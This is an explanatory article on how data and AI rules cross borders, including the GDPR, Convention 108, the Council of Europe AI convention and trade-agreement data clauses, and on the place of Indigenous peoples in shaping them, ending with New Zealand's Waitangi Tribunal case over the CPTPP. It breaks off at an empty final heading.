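# Global standards for AI and data law, and the part of Indigenous and marginalised peoples in writing them

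## What is global data law, and who is missing from its making?

Global data law would be a common set of binding rules, agreed by most states, on collecting, using and moving data. No such set exists. Countries have their own data protection statutes, some groups of countries have treaties or trade agreements with clauses on data, and companies follow technical specifications written by committees of engineers. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made the lack of shared rules more noticeable, because a developer can gather text, images and sound from almost anywhere, process them in one country and sell the resulting model in another.

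Some legal scholars use "global data law" to mean an existing field of research. Angelina Fisher, Benedict Kingsbury and Thomas Streinz started a working group under that name in 2021. Guarini Global's *ICON-S Mundo Working Group* describes the field as covering data ownership, licensing contracts and the ways governments claim jurisdiction over data. The group's own page, ICON-S's *Global Data Law*, describes data-law initiatives by the United States, the European Union (EU), China and India as having worldwide effect, and Indigenous peoples as groups trying to safeguard their own data on a smaller scale.

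In *Decolonisation, Global Data Law, and Indigenous Data Sovereignty*, Roberts and Montoya (2022) asked whether a global data law is the answer to unequal protection, and argued that Indigenous and marginalised peoples belong at the centre of that debate.

### Binding law, soft law and technical standards

Binding law comes from legislatures, regulators acting under their authority, and governments that ratify treaties. The best-known data statute is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018. Schwartz (2019) reports in *Global Data Privacy* that many people now regard it as a privacy law for the whole world. A company that breaks the GDPR faces investigation by a national authority, orders to stop, claims for compensation, and fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Treaties bind states. When a state breaks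 one, another state usually brings the complaint to the tribunal or committee the treaty provides, though some treaties provide none. A person harmed by the breach often has no claim until national law contains the same rule.

Soft law consists of principles, declarations and recommendations that states accept without taking on a legal duty. Bodies that produce it include the United Nations (UN) General Assembly; UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture; and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Nobody can sue over a breach alone, but a government that ignores a declaration risks criticism from UN committees, difficult questions at its next review and less credibility when it criticises others. Soft law can also lead to binding law. In 2021 Canada's Parliament passed an act committing the federal government to bring Canadian law into line with the UN's declaration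 on Indigenous rights.

A technical standard is a written specification, such as an audio file format, a test for bias or a procedure for managing the risks of an AI system. The main standards bodies are ISO and IEC, whose members are national standards organisations; ITU, a UN agency with states as members and companies as participants; and the IEEE Standards Association, which grew out of an engineers' professional society. Most standards are voluntary, so a firm can ignore one without breaking the law, though it may lose a certificate or a customer. Compliance is no longer really voluntary once a statute or a government buyer requires it.

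### Peoples, states and seats

International law has no single binding definition of Indigenous Peoples. The term usually describes peoples who identify as Indigenous, have their own institutions, and have ties to a territory that predate colonisation or the present state. The United Nations (2026) counts more than 476 million Indigenous people, around 6.2 per cent of the world's population.

"Marginalised peoples" is a looser term that covers groups with little power over decisions that affect them. Roberts and Montoya's examples include a community in Burundi, put at risk when a European charity working on drinking water published location data, and queer, trans, Black and Indigenous communities under surveillance in the United States. These groups have different complaints and would want different rules, which is a reason to name the group wherever possible.

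The Global South, which some authors call the Global Majority, loosely means the states of Africa, Latin America, Asia and Oceania that have less wealth or less power in world institutions. Because the term classifies states, it leaves out Indigenous peoples in rich ones, such as Inuit in Canada, Māori in New Zealand and Sámi in the Nordic countries. Nanda and Kaur (2026), in *Not 'Just' Data*, add that the North–South distinction is often inadequate for digital technology, because a few companies' control over platforms also burdens disenfranchised communities in the North.

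Giving governments of the Global South more seats in negotiations on global data rules, as much writing on the subject proposes, may be a good idea, but it would not give the peoples within their borders seats of their own. A delegation takes instructions from its government, which may hold the data in dispute. *Right of Indigenous Peoples to data*, by the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2025), a panel that advises the UN's Human Rights Council, cites a submission about India's programme to digitise land records. According to the submission, the programme dispossessed Adivasi communities because the records did not allow for collective ownership. More influence for India's government in data negotiations would not by itself have helped them.

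Some governments deny that a people is Indigenous. Japan recognises the Ainu as Indigenous but has refused to recognise Ryukyuans. Alexyss McClellan-Ufugusuku, an Uchinaanchu from the Ryukyu islands, spoke about AI to the Expert Mechanism in Geneva in July 2026 on behalf of the Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus, in *EMRIP19* (2026). Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia each govern part of the Sámi homeland, and all four can send delegations to a meeting that has no delegation chosen by the Sámi. The UN's own human rights bodies have not settled how Indigenous peoples should be represented. A draft resolution before the UN Human Rights Council (2025) recalled discussions held every year from 2019 to 2022 on enhancing the participation of Indigenous representatives in the council's meetings.

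### What the UN declaration provides

The main international text on these questions is the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (UNDRIP), which is soft law. The UN General Assembly (2007) adopted it on 13 September 2007 after long negotiations that included Indigenous representatives. UNDRIP does not define Indigenous Peoples; under article 33, they determine their own identity and membership.

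Article 18 entitles Indigenous Peoples to a part in decisions that bear on their rights, and the people who speak for them must be "chosen by themselves in accordance with their own procedures". A ministry that picks an Indigenous adviser itself does not meet this requirement, however able the adviser is.

Under article 19 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, states must consult and cooperate in good faith with the peoples concerned, through those peoples' own representative institutions, "in order to obtain their free, prior and informed consent" before adopting and implementing legislative or administrative measures that may affect them. Lawyers and governments disagree about whether this amounts to a veto. Those who read article 19 as a duty to consult contrast it with the blunter wording of article 10, under which no relocation "shall take place without" consent.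 Those who read it more strongly reply that a consultation whose stated purpose is consent has failed if the answer is no and the state goes ahead.

Even as soft law, the article also binds only states. It calls for legislative measures, which a company that copies recordings from the web cannot adopt. Article 41 adds that UN agencies and other intergovernmental organisations, which include ITU, shall establish ways to ensure that Indigenous peoples participate in issues affecting them. It does not mention non-governmental bodies such as ISO and the IEEE Standards Association.

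Article 31 comes closest to covering data, a word that appears nowhere in the declaration. It gives Indigenous Peoples a right to "maintain, control, protect and develop" their heritage, knowledge and traditional cultural expressions, including oral traditions and literatures, and their intellectual property in all of these. States must work with Indigenous Peoples to take effective measures to recognise and protect these rights. The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples infers a right to data from many articles, including 18, 19 and 31. The inference seems sound for songs and stories but needs more argument for, say, mobile phone records.

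Free, prior and informed consent means agreement given without pressure, before the decision, with full information, through a people's own institutions. A people gives this consent collectively, unlike the consent individuals give on websites. Every speaker on a tape might sign a form without the community's own authorities having decided anything. The Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus argued that clicking a box is not consent to the use of Indigenous knowledge in AI, because the knowledge is collective and decisions about it must follow customary law and the community's own procedures.

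### One recording, three countries

Suppose a linguist records an elder telling a traditional story in a Zapotec community in southern Mexico. A university archive in Germany stores the recording and puts it online. A company in the United States downloads it, along with thousands of other recordings, and uses them to train a speech recognition model.

Mexican privacy law covers the elder as an identifiable individual. A federal law on the cultural heritage of Indigenous and Afro-Mexican peoples, which Congress approved in January 2022, may also protect the community. Roberts and Montoya describe it as extending to collective intellectual property and traditional knowledge. Under the law as passed, outsiders may need authorisation to use such heritage, and unauthorised use can be an infringement or a crime. A traditional story fits this law better than a recorded list of verbs does. But the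 UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, drawing on a submission from Mexico, reports that the country has no policy on Indigenous data sovereignty and therefore lacks mechanisms for free, prior and informed consent to the collection and use of data. The linguist could well get the elder's signature without the community having made any decision.

The GDPR applies because the archive is established in Germany, even if the elder has never been to Europe. The elder can ask for a copy, object to a use or request erasure, subject to exceptions for research and archives. This protection ends at death, unless national law extends it. The community never has a comparable right because data protection laws, as Nanda and Kaur argue, treat rights and harms as individual matters. The European Union said in July 2026 that Indigenous Peoples should participate in governing AI systems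 that affect them, with respect for free, prior and informed consent, but the GDPR has no procedure for a people to give or refuse that consent. Copyright is little help either, because rights in a recording usually go to whoever made it, and an old story with no known author has generally fallen outside copyright. Mexican officials have no power to enforce their country's heritage law in Germany.

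The last step has the fewest rules. American privacy law varies from state to state, and state statutes mostly protect the state's own residents. The GDPR covers a company without an EU establishment only when it offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there, and the elder is in Mexico. It may apply if the company has a European office involved in the work. The university, rather than the community, might sue over copyright, and the outcome would depend on whether training counts as fair use, an American exception on which judges have differed. A technical standard could include a requirement to record where a dataset came from, but the company would have to follow it only if a law, contract or buyer said so. Articles 31 and 11 support the community at every step, and under article 11 states should provide redress for cultural property taken without consent,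 but neither article gives the community a court to go to.

OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model, in September 2022. It was trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours of te reo Māori, the Māori language, according to *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023). The Papa Reo project, a Māori language technology team, responded with an essay, *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). The team's main questions, quoted in a blog post of the same title (Willison, 2023), were where the developers had found Indigenous data, who had let them use it, and who had authorised them to build something new from it and release the result openly. These questions are about permission, and a developer could answer all of them without having broken a privacy law.

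Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster behind Papa Reo, declined to upload its archive to the popular global platforms because their terms of use require users to sign over certain rights. According to the NVIDIA blog post *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, the broadcaster built its own platform, Whare Kōrero, which holds about 1,000 hours of speech from native speakers, some born in the late nineteenth century. This gives Te Hiku Media control over its own archive, but not over te reo audio elsewhere on the web.

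### Data sovereignty, data colonialism and digital colonialism

Indigenous data sovereignty is the positive claim in this debate. The standard definition, from a 2016 book of that title edited by Tahu Kukutai and John Taylor, describes it as the right of Indigenous Peoples to "own, control, access and possess" data that come from them and concern their members, territories, customs or systems of knowledge. The Expert Mechanism uses nearly the same words, and counts as Indigenous data any information, including language, that is about Indigenous Peoples, comes from them or may affect them, whatever its format. By that test, the Zapotec recording remains Indigenous data after the elder dies and after someone removes the elder's name, even though a privacy statute may no longer apply. The Expert Mechanism also separates sovereignty, which only the peoples can exercise, from governance, which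 a company or ministry holding the data can put into practice. The CARE principles, a short set of expectations for such holders written by Indigenous people, belong to governance.

Couldry and Mejias (2018), in *Data colonialism*, argued that turning daily life into a stream of data for profit continues the historical appropriation of territory and resources by other means. They compared colonisers, who treated land as there for the taking, with companies that treat data as a natural by-product of human activity, even though somebody has to build the systems that capture it. In their account, nearly everyone with a phone is subject to appropriation, in London as well as Lagos, though not equally.

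Michael Kwet's concept of digital colonialism focuses instead on who owns the infrastructure. In a 2019 article, Kwet described the United States as reinventing colonialism in the Global South through its domination of digital technology (abstract reprinted by Statewatch in *The new issue of Race and Class*). Roberts and Montoya draw on his later essay, *Digital colonialism*, to define the term generally as the use of digital technology for political, economic and social domination of another nation or territory. In the example of the recording, Couldry and Mejias's concept describes the taking of the elder's speech, while Kwet's describes the community's position a few years later, when the only good transcription tool for its language may belong to a foreign company. Consent rules would address the taking but do little about the community's dependence on that company.

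### The question Roberts and Montoya asked

Roberts and Montoya begin with the uneven state of data protection, which varies by country and, in the United States, by state. This patchwork makes compliance hard for businesses trying to behave well, and lets large corporations collect data freely where protection is weak, mostly in the Global South. They doubt that a global data law is the answer, because a "one-size fits all" system will not work in a world with such different tolerances for oversight and surveillance. They also think that the United States, China, the EU and other wealthy powers should not be solely responsible for global rules.

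They mistakenly write in passing that the GDPR protects only the privacy of EU citizens. The regulation protects people in the EU whatever their nationality, so a Brazilian student in Lisbon has the same rights as a Portuguese neighbour. It also covers people elsewhere when an organisation established in the EU handles their data.

Their central claim is that Indigenous and marginalised peoples belong "not at the margins but at the centre" of debates on global standards for data and law. Citing Couldry and Mejias's article on data colonialism, they write that attempts at decolonisation will otherwise only strengthen colonialism. An earlier blog version, Accel AI's *Global Data Law and Decolonisation*, has almost the same sentence but cites a different article by the same pair.

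Some writers use "decolonisation" to mean the return of land and power, while others mean the reform of institutions or a change in ways of thinking. Roberts and Montoya call for a full overhaul of capitalism and consumerism. Without it, they say, adding to or amending laws will inadvertently reproduce colonialism.

Their practical suggestions are more modest. They want Indigenous data sovereignty to guide any global data law, because they hold that sovereignty is not only for states. They take up Mejias's proposal for a Non-Aligned Technologies Movement, named after the bloc of countries that refused to side with either Cold War superpower. Its members would be communities and civil society groups, not necessarily nations, that declare themselves non-aligned with the United States and China. They ask policymakers to begin by listening to the people who have been silenced most. They end their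 discussion of law by quoting, apparently with approval, a call for basic principles on which countries can agree, so they seem to object to a uniform code and not to every common rule. They do not explain what being at the centre would mean in a negotiation: who would choose the representatives, whether those representatives would vote, or what would happen if they refused.

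## How do data rules cross borders without a global law?

A data rule can apply to people in another country without a global treaty. A jurisdiction with a large market can apply its own statute to foreign companies, states can join a treaty drafted elsewhere, and trade partners can include data clauses in a deal that is mainly about tariffs. These processes take place between governments and companies, and Indigenous peoples have had to argue for a say in them. The best-documented attempt is the challenge Māori claimants brought in New Zealand over a Pacific trade agreement.

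### European law outside Europe

The GDPR applies to companies that monitor people in the EU from abroad, but it is hard to enforce against them. Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial recognition database from photographs on the web, has no office in the EU. The Dutch data protection authority still fined it €30.5 million in September 2024, after regulators in Italy, Greece and France had each fined it €20 million. Clearview called the Dutch decision unenforceable, and it may be right, because a Dutch regulator cannot seize assets in New York without an American court's help.

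The regulation probably has more influence through its rules on exporting data. A company in the EU that wants to send personal data to, say, a call centre in Nairobi needs a legal basis for the transfer. The simplest is an adequacy decision, a finding by the European Commission that a country protects personal data well enough. Data can then flow there almost as freely as to another EU state. Without such a finding, the exporter usually signs standard contractual clauses, a Commission template under which the call centre promises to follow European rules that no Kenyan legislature voted for. The people whose data it handles can enforce many of those promises.

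To reach an adequacy decision, Commission officials examine a country's privacy law, the independence of its regulator, its international commitments and the power of its police and intelligence services to access data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, gives an opinion, and representatives of the member states vote. The Commission must review the decision at least every four years. The EU's Court of Justice set the standard in 2015, when it held that foreign protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's own, though not identical. On that basis the court struck down one arrangement with the United States in 2015 and its successor in 2020, both times largely because of American surveillance. In 2023 Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for continuing to send Europeans' data to the United States under contractual clauses.

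At the end of 2025, fifteen countries and territories had adequacy decisions, among them Argentina, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Uruguay. The decision for the United States covers only companies that sign up to a special framework. No African state had one, although the EU and Kenya had opened talks in 2024.

A government may make concessions to get the EU to recognise its data protection as adequate, as Japan did in 2019. Japanese law fell short of the European standard on several points, so Japan's regulator wrote supplementary rules that apply only to data arriving from the EU. Information about a European's sexual orientation, for example, gained stronger protection in Japan than the same information about a Japanese person. Japan recognised European law as adequate at the same time. But the EU was protecting its own residents, and its adequacy test does not consider whether a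 country lets Indigenous peoples make collective decisions about data. New Zealand, for example, passed in 2012 with a privacy law built around the individual.

### How far the European model spread

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the EU's power to set rules for the world without negotiating them. In her account, a company that wants European customers has to meet European standards. If running two systems costs more than running one, it applies the stricter standard everywhere. Having paid for compliance, it may then lobby its own government to impose the same rules on its domestic competitors. Governments have a further reason to copy the EU's data rules, because personal data can flow more freely from the EU to countries whose protections it has judged adequate.

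Companies' behaviour gives mixed support to the first part of this. When the GDPR took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended its main individual rights to customers worldwide. Facebook instead moved about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from terms of service with its Irish company to terms with its American one, which took them out of the regulation's reach. A platform can often sort its users by country with software, while a carmaker may find it costly to build a separate engine for each market.

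Legislatures have copied more consistently. Graham Greenleaf, who has tracked privacy laws for decades, counted 172 countries with data privacy laws in early 2025. In an earlier study, he checked 33 laws from outside Europe for ten features that set the EU's 1995 directive, the GDPR's predecessor, apart from the OECD's looser guidelines. On average, the laws had seven. This is strong evidence that the laws resemble the directive, but weaker evidence that the directive caused the resemblance, because a legislature may copy a neighbour, follow a consultant's draft or want the same protections for its own reasons. In *Global Data Privacy*, Schwartz also emphasises negotiation and the appeal of the European model itself.

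Laws that copy the GDPR also leave parts of it out. India's 2023 data protection act, much like the GDPR, covers foreign companies that offer goods or services in the country, but it lets the government exempt its own agencies and allows transfers to any country the government has not restricted. China's 2021 law has rules on consent and access that resemble Europe's, but it also requires official security assessments for many data exports and does little to restrain the state.

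The main objection to this borrowing is that the GDPR depends on institutions that many countries lack. It needs a well-funded regulator free of government control, courts that hear privacy claims within a reasonable time, and companies with staff to keep the records. Uganda put its data protection office under the government's information technology authority. Kenya passed its law in November 2019 and had no data commissioner for a year. A small firm in Kampala faces paperwork designed for larger European companies, while a foreign platform has lawyers to handle it. Laws modelled on the GDPR also share its focus on individuals, which Nanda and Kaur criticise.

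Still, a Kenyan case suggests that the model can work outside Europe. Worldcoin, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, scanned Kenyans' irises in return for cryptocurrency. In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered the company to delete the biometric data it had collected. The company had not carried out a proper data protection impact assessment, and the court ruled that consent obtained with a payment was invalid. Both the assessment and the test for consent closely follow European law. The borrowed law worked because Kenyan organisations could use it to bring a case under a Kenyan statute. However, the people it protected were individuals, and a community objecting to the use of its language would have had a harder time.

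Countries that copied the GDPR have also tied themselves to a law that the EU can change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed loosening parts of it, including the rules on using personal data to develop AI. A government outside the EU has no vote on such changes, even if it rewrote its own law to satisfy the Commission.

### Treaties that outsiders can join

Convention 108, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 1981, was the first binding international treaty on data protection. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. Countries outside the Council can join the convention by invitation, and Argentina, Cabo Verde, Mauritius, Mexico, Morocco, Senegal, Tunisia and Uruguay have done so. Together with the 46 members and Russia, which remained a party after the Council expelled it in 2022, they bring the total to 55 parties.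 A state that joins must put the convention's principles into domestic law. Joining also helps a country seeking an adequacy decision, because the Commission should take accession into account under the GDPR's preamble.

A 2018 protocol would update the treaty, and the new version is known as Convention 108+. It would add duties to report data breaches, protection for genetic and biometric data, and a right for people to learn the reasoning behind data processing when its results are applied to them. A committee would examine a country's law before the country could join. The protocol needs 38 parties to ratify it and was still a few short in 2025.

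The treaty depends heavily on goodwill, even among states that have joined. In 2018 Mexico acceded to both the original convention and an additional protocol that requires a fully independent supervisory authority. In March 2025 it abolished its independent authority and gave the work to a government ministry. The treaty has no court where a Mexican or another member state could challenge this. In the earlier example of a Zapotec elder's recording, Mexico and Germany are parties to Convention 108, but the United States, where the company trains its model, is not. The elder therefore has individual rights under the treaty in Mexico and Germany, but the Zapotec community has no rights under it.

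The African Union adopted its own treaty, the Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection (the Malabo Convention), in June 2014. It covers electronic commerce and cybercrime as well as data protection and, unlike Convention 108, is open only to the union's 55 member states. It came into force in June 2023, after nine years, when enough states had ratified it to meet the required fifteen. Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, three of the continent's largest digital economies, had not ratified it.

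The Malabo Convention requires each party to set up an independent data protection authority. It also bars controllers from sending personal data outside the African Union unless the receiving state ensures adequate protection. African governments thus adopted Europe's adequacy test, which could in principle give them the same leverage over foreign companies that Europe has. In practice their leverage is slight, because each African regulator would make its own finding about, say, the United States, whereas the European Commission decides for a market of about 450 million people. The African Continental Free Trade Area agreement may do more, through a digital trade protocol with an annex on cross-border data transfers.

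### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The first binding international treaty on AI is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, whose full title also names human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A Council of Europe committee negotiated it between 2022 and 2024. The negotiators were the 46 member states, the EU and eleven other countries: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. No African state took part. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society, universities and industry had observer status.

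A party to the convention must ensure that AI systems used by its public authorities are consistent with human rights throughout their life cycle, and must provide for transparency, oversight, risk assessment and remedies. For private companies, it can either declare that it will apply the convention's duties to them or address the risks by other measures. Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security, and the convention does not cover national defence. Governments report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically afterwards, but there is no court to enforce the convention and there are no fines for breaching it.

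Civil society groups objected to both the text and the drafting process. In early 2023, reportedly at the request of the United States, the committee moved the drafting into a group for governments only. Observers could still attend plenary meetings, but not the sessions where delegates settled the wording. A year later, dozens of organisations published an open letter opposing a blanket exemption for companies and for national security. The EU's data protection supervisor warned in March 2024 that the convention risked being a missed opportunity. Governments' argument for flexibility was that the United States would not sign a treaty imposing European-style duties on its companies, and that a treaty without the country that has most of the leading developers would achieve little. The clause on private companies resulted from that bargain.

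The convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU signed that day. Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine followed in the first half of 2025. A signature does not yet bind a state to the treaty's terms. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three from Council of Europe members, and it received none in its first year.

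Article 18 requires parties to take account of the needs of children and disabled people. No article does the same for Indigenous peoples, although states with large Indigenous populations, including Canada, Mexico and Peru, took part in the negotiations. Indigenous people would have to rely on general clauses, such as those on non-discrimination and on considering the views of people whose rights a system may affect.

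### Data clauses in trade agreements

Trade agreements are enforceable. If a panel finds that a state has broken its commitments, the state must change the measure or face retaliation, usually higher tariffs on its exports. Data clauses began to appear regularly in these agreements in the 2010s. Many are modelled on the electronic commerce chapter of the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), which eleven Pacific countries signed in 2018 after the United States left an earlier version. The United Kingdom joined in December 2024.

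*Protecting Policy Space for Indigenous Data Sovereignty Under International Digital Trade Law* (Mitchell and Samlidis, 2024) examines the chapter clause by clause. Article 14.11 requires each government to allow the electronic transfer of information, including personal information, across borders when a business from a member country needs it to operate. Article 14.13 bars governments from requiring such a business to "use or locate computing facilities" in their territory as a condition for doing business there, which lawyers call forced data localisation. Both articles begin by recognising that governments may have their own regulatory requirements, but a law keeping Indigenous data on servers at home would, on its face, break both.

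The government could then defend the law under an exception. It would have to show that the law pursues a legitimate public policy objective and is not applied in a way that amounts to arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. The law's restrictions must also be no "greater than are required to achieve the objective".

Mitchell and Samlidis test this on an imaginary law under which an Indigenous person must get the consent of the whole group before using a DNA-tracing service. The objective looks legitimate, since the CPTPP's preamble mentions Indigenous rights and traditional knowledge. The law would make business harder for every company, foreign or domestic, but for a reason connected with its purpose. If it banned foreign companies but not local ones, the discrimination would have nothing to do with consent and the defence would probably fail. A complaining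 government might still propose alternatives, such as letting the group appoint representatives to consent on its behalf or giving members a fixed period in which to object. If those options would let more data out without the group's agreement, they would not give equal protection and the law should survive.

They also emphasise the word "required". World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements more often use "necessary", which panels have interpreted quite strictly, so the negotiators presumably chose a different word to give governments more leeway. This reading is plausible, but no panel has confirmed it.

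Other agreements contain the same types of provisions, but on different terms. The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP) includes China, Japan, Australia, New Zealand and Southeast Asian countries. The United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA) replaced the North American Free Trade Agreement in 2020.

| Agreement | Data transfers | Local servers | Test for a restriction on data transfers |
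|---|---|---|---|
| CPTPP | Governments must allow them for business | Ban, with a public policy exception | No greater than "required" |
| RCEP | Governments may not prevent them for business | Ban, with a public policy exception | The government that adopts the measure decides whether it is necessary |
| USMCA | Governments may not prohibit or restrict them for business | Ban, with no public policy exception in the clause | No greater than "necessary" |

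RCEP leaves governments the most room, and its dispute procedure does not cover the electronic commerce chapter. The USMCA's ban on localisation is the hardest to avoid, which Mitchell and Samlidis take as a sign of how much it mattered to the parties. But article 32.5 of the USMCA is a general exception for measures a government deems necessary to fulfil its legal obligations to Indigenous peoples. It might cover a Canadian law that carried out a constitutional duty to First Nations, but it might not cover a protection that First Nations wanted and Canada did not legally owe them.

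### The WTO text and the US–Malaysia deal

Australia, Japan and Singapore led talks among a group of WTO members on broader rules, and in July 2024 they published an agreed text on electronic commerce. It covers electronic signatures and invoices, paperless customs, online consumer protection, open government data and a ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions, but it has no binding clause on data flows or localisation. The United States had withdrawn its support for such clauses in October 2023, saying it needed room to regulate its own technology companies. It did not endorse the text, and neither did Brazil or Indonesia. The text includes an exception for measures in favour of Indigenous peoples, similar to one that New Zealand has put in its own agreements for years.

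The text is finished but has not become part of WTO law. Adding an agreement among only some members requires the consensus of all 166, and India has opposed such additions. Maciel (2026), in *Data and Digital Trade Law*, describes trade rules on data as developing mainly outside the WTO. Parts of the text may still spread through regional deals. PECC (2025), a network of business people, academics and officials from around the Pacific, recommended adopting the text as the baseline for an upgraded e-commerce chapter in the CPTPP. It also proposed widening the chapter to cover the digital economy in general, including cloud computing, data-sharing and AI governance. If governments accept this advice, trade negotiators will also write rules on AI.

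The United States returned to data clauses in 2025, this time through an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade signed on 26 October with Malaysia, whose exports then faced a 19 per cent American tariff. Malaysia agreed to allow data transfers for business "with appropriate protections", not to discriminate against American digital services, not to impose digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies, and not to require American firms to hand over source code as a condition of doing business. It also agreed to consult Washington before concluding a digital trade agreement with another country if that agreement would jeopardise essential American interests. Separately, it undertook to exempt American platforms and cloud providers from its plan to make foreign ones pay into a domestic fund.

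The consultation clause goes beyond anything in the CPTPP because it affects Malaysia's freedom to make rules with third countries. The data clause is also much vaguer than article 14.11. "Appropriate protections" might cover a law safeguarding the knowledge of the Orang Asli, the Indigenous peoples of the Malay Peninsula, but the clause has no test for deciding whether it does. Malaysia's position in the CPTPP was already fairly weak. According to Mitchell and Samlidis, its reservation covers only new licences and permits that help Bumiputera, a legal category that includes the Malay majority as well as Indigenous groups, to take part in the market. Chile's reservation covers any measure giving rights or preferences to Indigenous peoples.

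### The Waitangi Tribunal case

In 1840 representatives of the British Crown and Māori chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi, te Tiriti o Waitangi in Māori. The Waitangi Tribunal, a permanent commission of inquiry set up in 1975, hears claims that the Crown, in practice the New Zealand government, has failed to honour the treaty. The government can reject most of the Tribunal's recommendations. In 2016 Māori claimants went to the Tribunal over the Trans-Pacific Partnership, the CPTPP's predecessor. The inquiry is known by its file number, Wai 2522, and its last stage dealt with electronic commerce.

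The claimants argued that Māori data is a taonga, a treasured possession, which the Treaty obliges the Crown to protect. They wanted the option of a system under which Māori would govern such data, possibly with a rule that it stay in New Zealand, and argued that the CPTPP closed off that option. They said that the further away a server is, the harder it becomes for Māori to exercise tino rangatiratanga, roughly self-determination or absolute authority, over the data it holds. They also objected that the agreement recognises privacy only for individuals, and thought it wrong in principle that a Māori system of data governance should have to fit within the exceptions to a trade agreement. The Crown replied that the CPTPP left all of these policy options open.

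In November 2021 the Tribunal reported on four articles of the chapter. It found that three of them, on data flows, localisation and source code, together posed significant risks to Māori interests. The source code article limits a government's power to demand access to a company's program, which matters if a regulator wants to inspect an algorithm for bias against Māori. The Tribunal found no breach in the fourth article, on equal treatment of digital products. It concluded that the Crown had broken the Treaty principles of partnership and active protection by committing New Zealand to the chapter.

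Accounts differ on what the Tribunal decided about data. RNZ's *Waitangi Tribunal finds Crown failed to meet Treaty obligations* reports that the Tribunal recognised data as part of mātauranga Māori, the body of Māori knowledge, and recognised this knowledge as a taonga. Mitchell and Samlidis report that the Tribunal did not directly rule on whether Māori data is a taonga, but held that protecting Māori knowledge includes questions of digital governance. This narrower account supports a claim over digitised genealogies or recordings of elders, but leaves open whether the Crown owes the same protection to, say, a Māori customer's electricity bills.

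The original complaints included the secrecy of the negotiations and the Crown's failure to engage with Māori, but the parties settled these in mediation, as the Waitangi Tribunal (2021) explained when it released the report. This left the Tribunal less to decide about consultation. According to a briefing by New Zealand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, *Wai 2522 E-commerce Report* (2022), the Tribunal still found that the Crown had not understood which Māori interests the chapter might affect, and so had not negotiated any protection for them beyond its existing policy.

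The Tribunal held that "predominant reliance on exceptions falls short of the active protection standard". It declined to measure harm by the chance of New Zealand losing a trade dispute, although it accepted that the government might well be able to protect Māori data under the exceptions. The exceptions were open to challenge, expert witnesses disagreed about their meaning, and ministers or officials might drop a good policy to avoid a dispute, an effect lawyers call regulatory chill.

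The Waitangi Tribunal found a breach but made no recommendations, which it acknowledged was perhaps novel. It pointed to changes the Crown had already made and to the difficulty of reopening a treaty with ten other countries. RNZ reported that Moana Maniapoto, one of the claimants, objected that the Crown had gone on negotiating along the same lines with the United Kingdom, the European Union and the WTO while the claimants waited. She asked to see the texts.

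### What the government did next

The mediation agreement of October 2020 had provided for a new body, Ngā Toki Whakarururanga, through which the claimants could influence trade policy. A group of Māori leaders called Te Taumata had signed a memorandum with MFAT a year earlier. MFAT helped fund both, and officials met Ngā Toki Whakarururanga at least 35 times between the Tribunal's report and MFAT's briefing of September 2022.

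Later agreements included some of this. The report came out so close to the end of talks with the United Kingdom that officials could secure only an early review of the digital chapter. They secured more in the EU agreement, in force since May 2024, which recognises New Zealand's ability to adopt measures that protect and promote Māori rights, interests, duties and responsibilities in digital trade. MFAT conceded that Māori did not always get the wording they wanted, and that it sometimes had to weigh their aims against wider New Zealand interests and what the other party would accept. It also records that Ngā Toki Whakarururanga acknowledged progress in the EU agreement but remained critical of it overall and maintained that it did not comply with the Treaty.

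The CPTPP did not change. Officials advised the trade minister, Damien O'Connor, to continue the engagement, look for chances to review the chapter and ask for a progress report after 18 months. They saw no need for a public announcement. Statistics New Zealand was already working with a group of iwi (tribal) leaders to design a model for governing Māori data.

In the briefing's main text, officials considered that the risk of "regulatory chill", or overly cautious policy, had not materialised, and cited the amount of domestic work on Māori data as evidence. But in an annex they described a letter they were preparing for other ministries to prevent it, which set out New Zealand's trade commitments and invited the ministries to get in touch. Both statements can be true, but the letter suggests that officials still saw some risk.

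The ministry also welcomed plans by Amazon, Google and Microsoft to build data centres in New Zealand, which would put more data under national jurisdiction. That data would still be subject to American jurisdiction, because the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities require a company subject to American law to produce data it controls, wherever it is stored. Maciel argues that having the infrastructure in a country does not create value there unless policy also changes who profits from digital markets.

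Māori opinion was divided too. The Federation of Māori Authorities, whose members run land and businesses, had supported the CPTPP. Māori exporters gain from open digital markets. A rule against sending data abroad could make it harder for a Māori company to serve customers in Australia, or for Māori living there to use their own records.

### How much room does the CPTPP leave?

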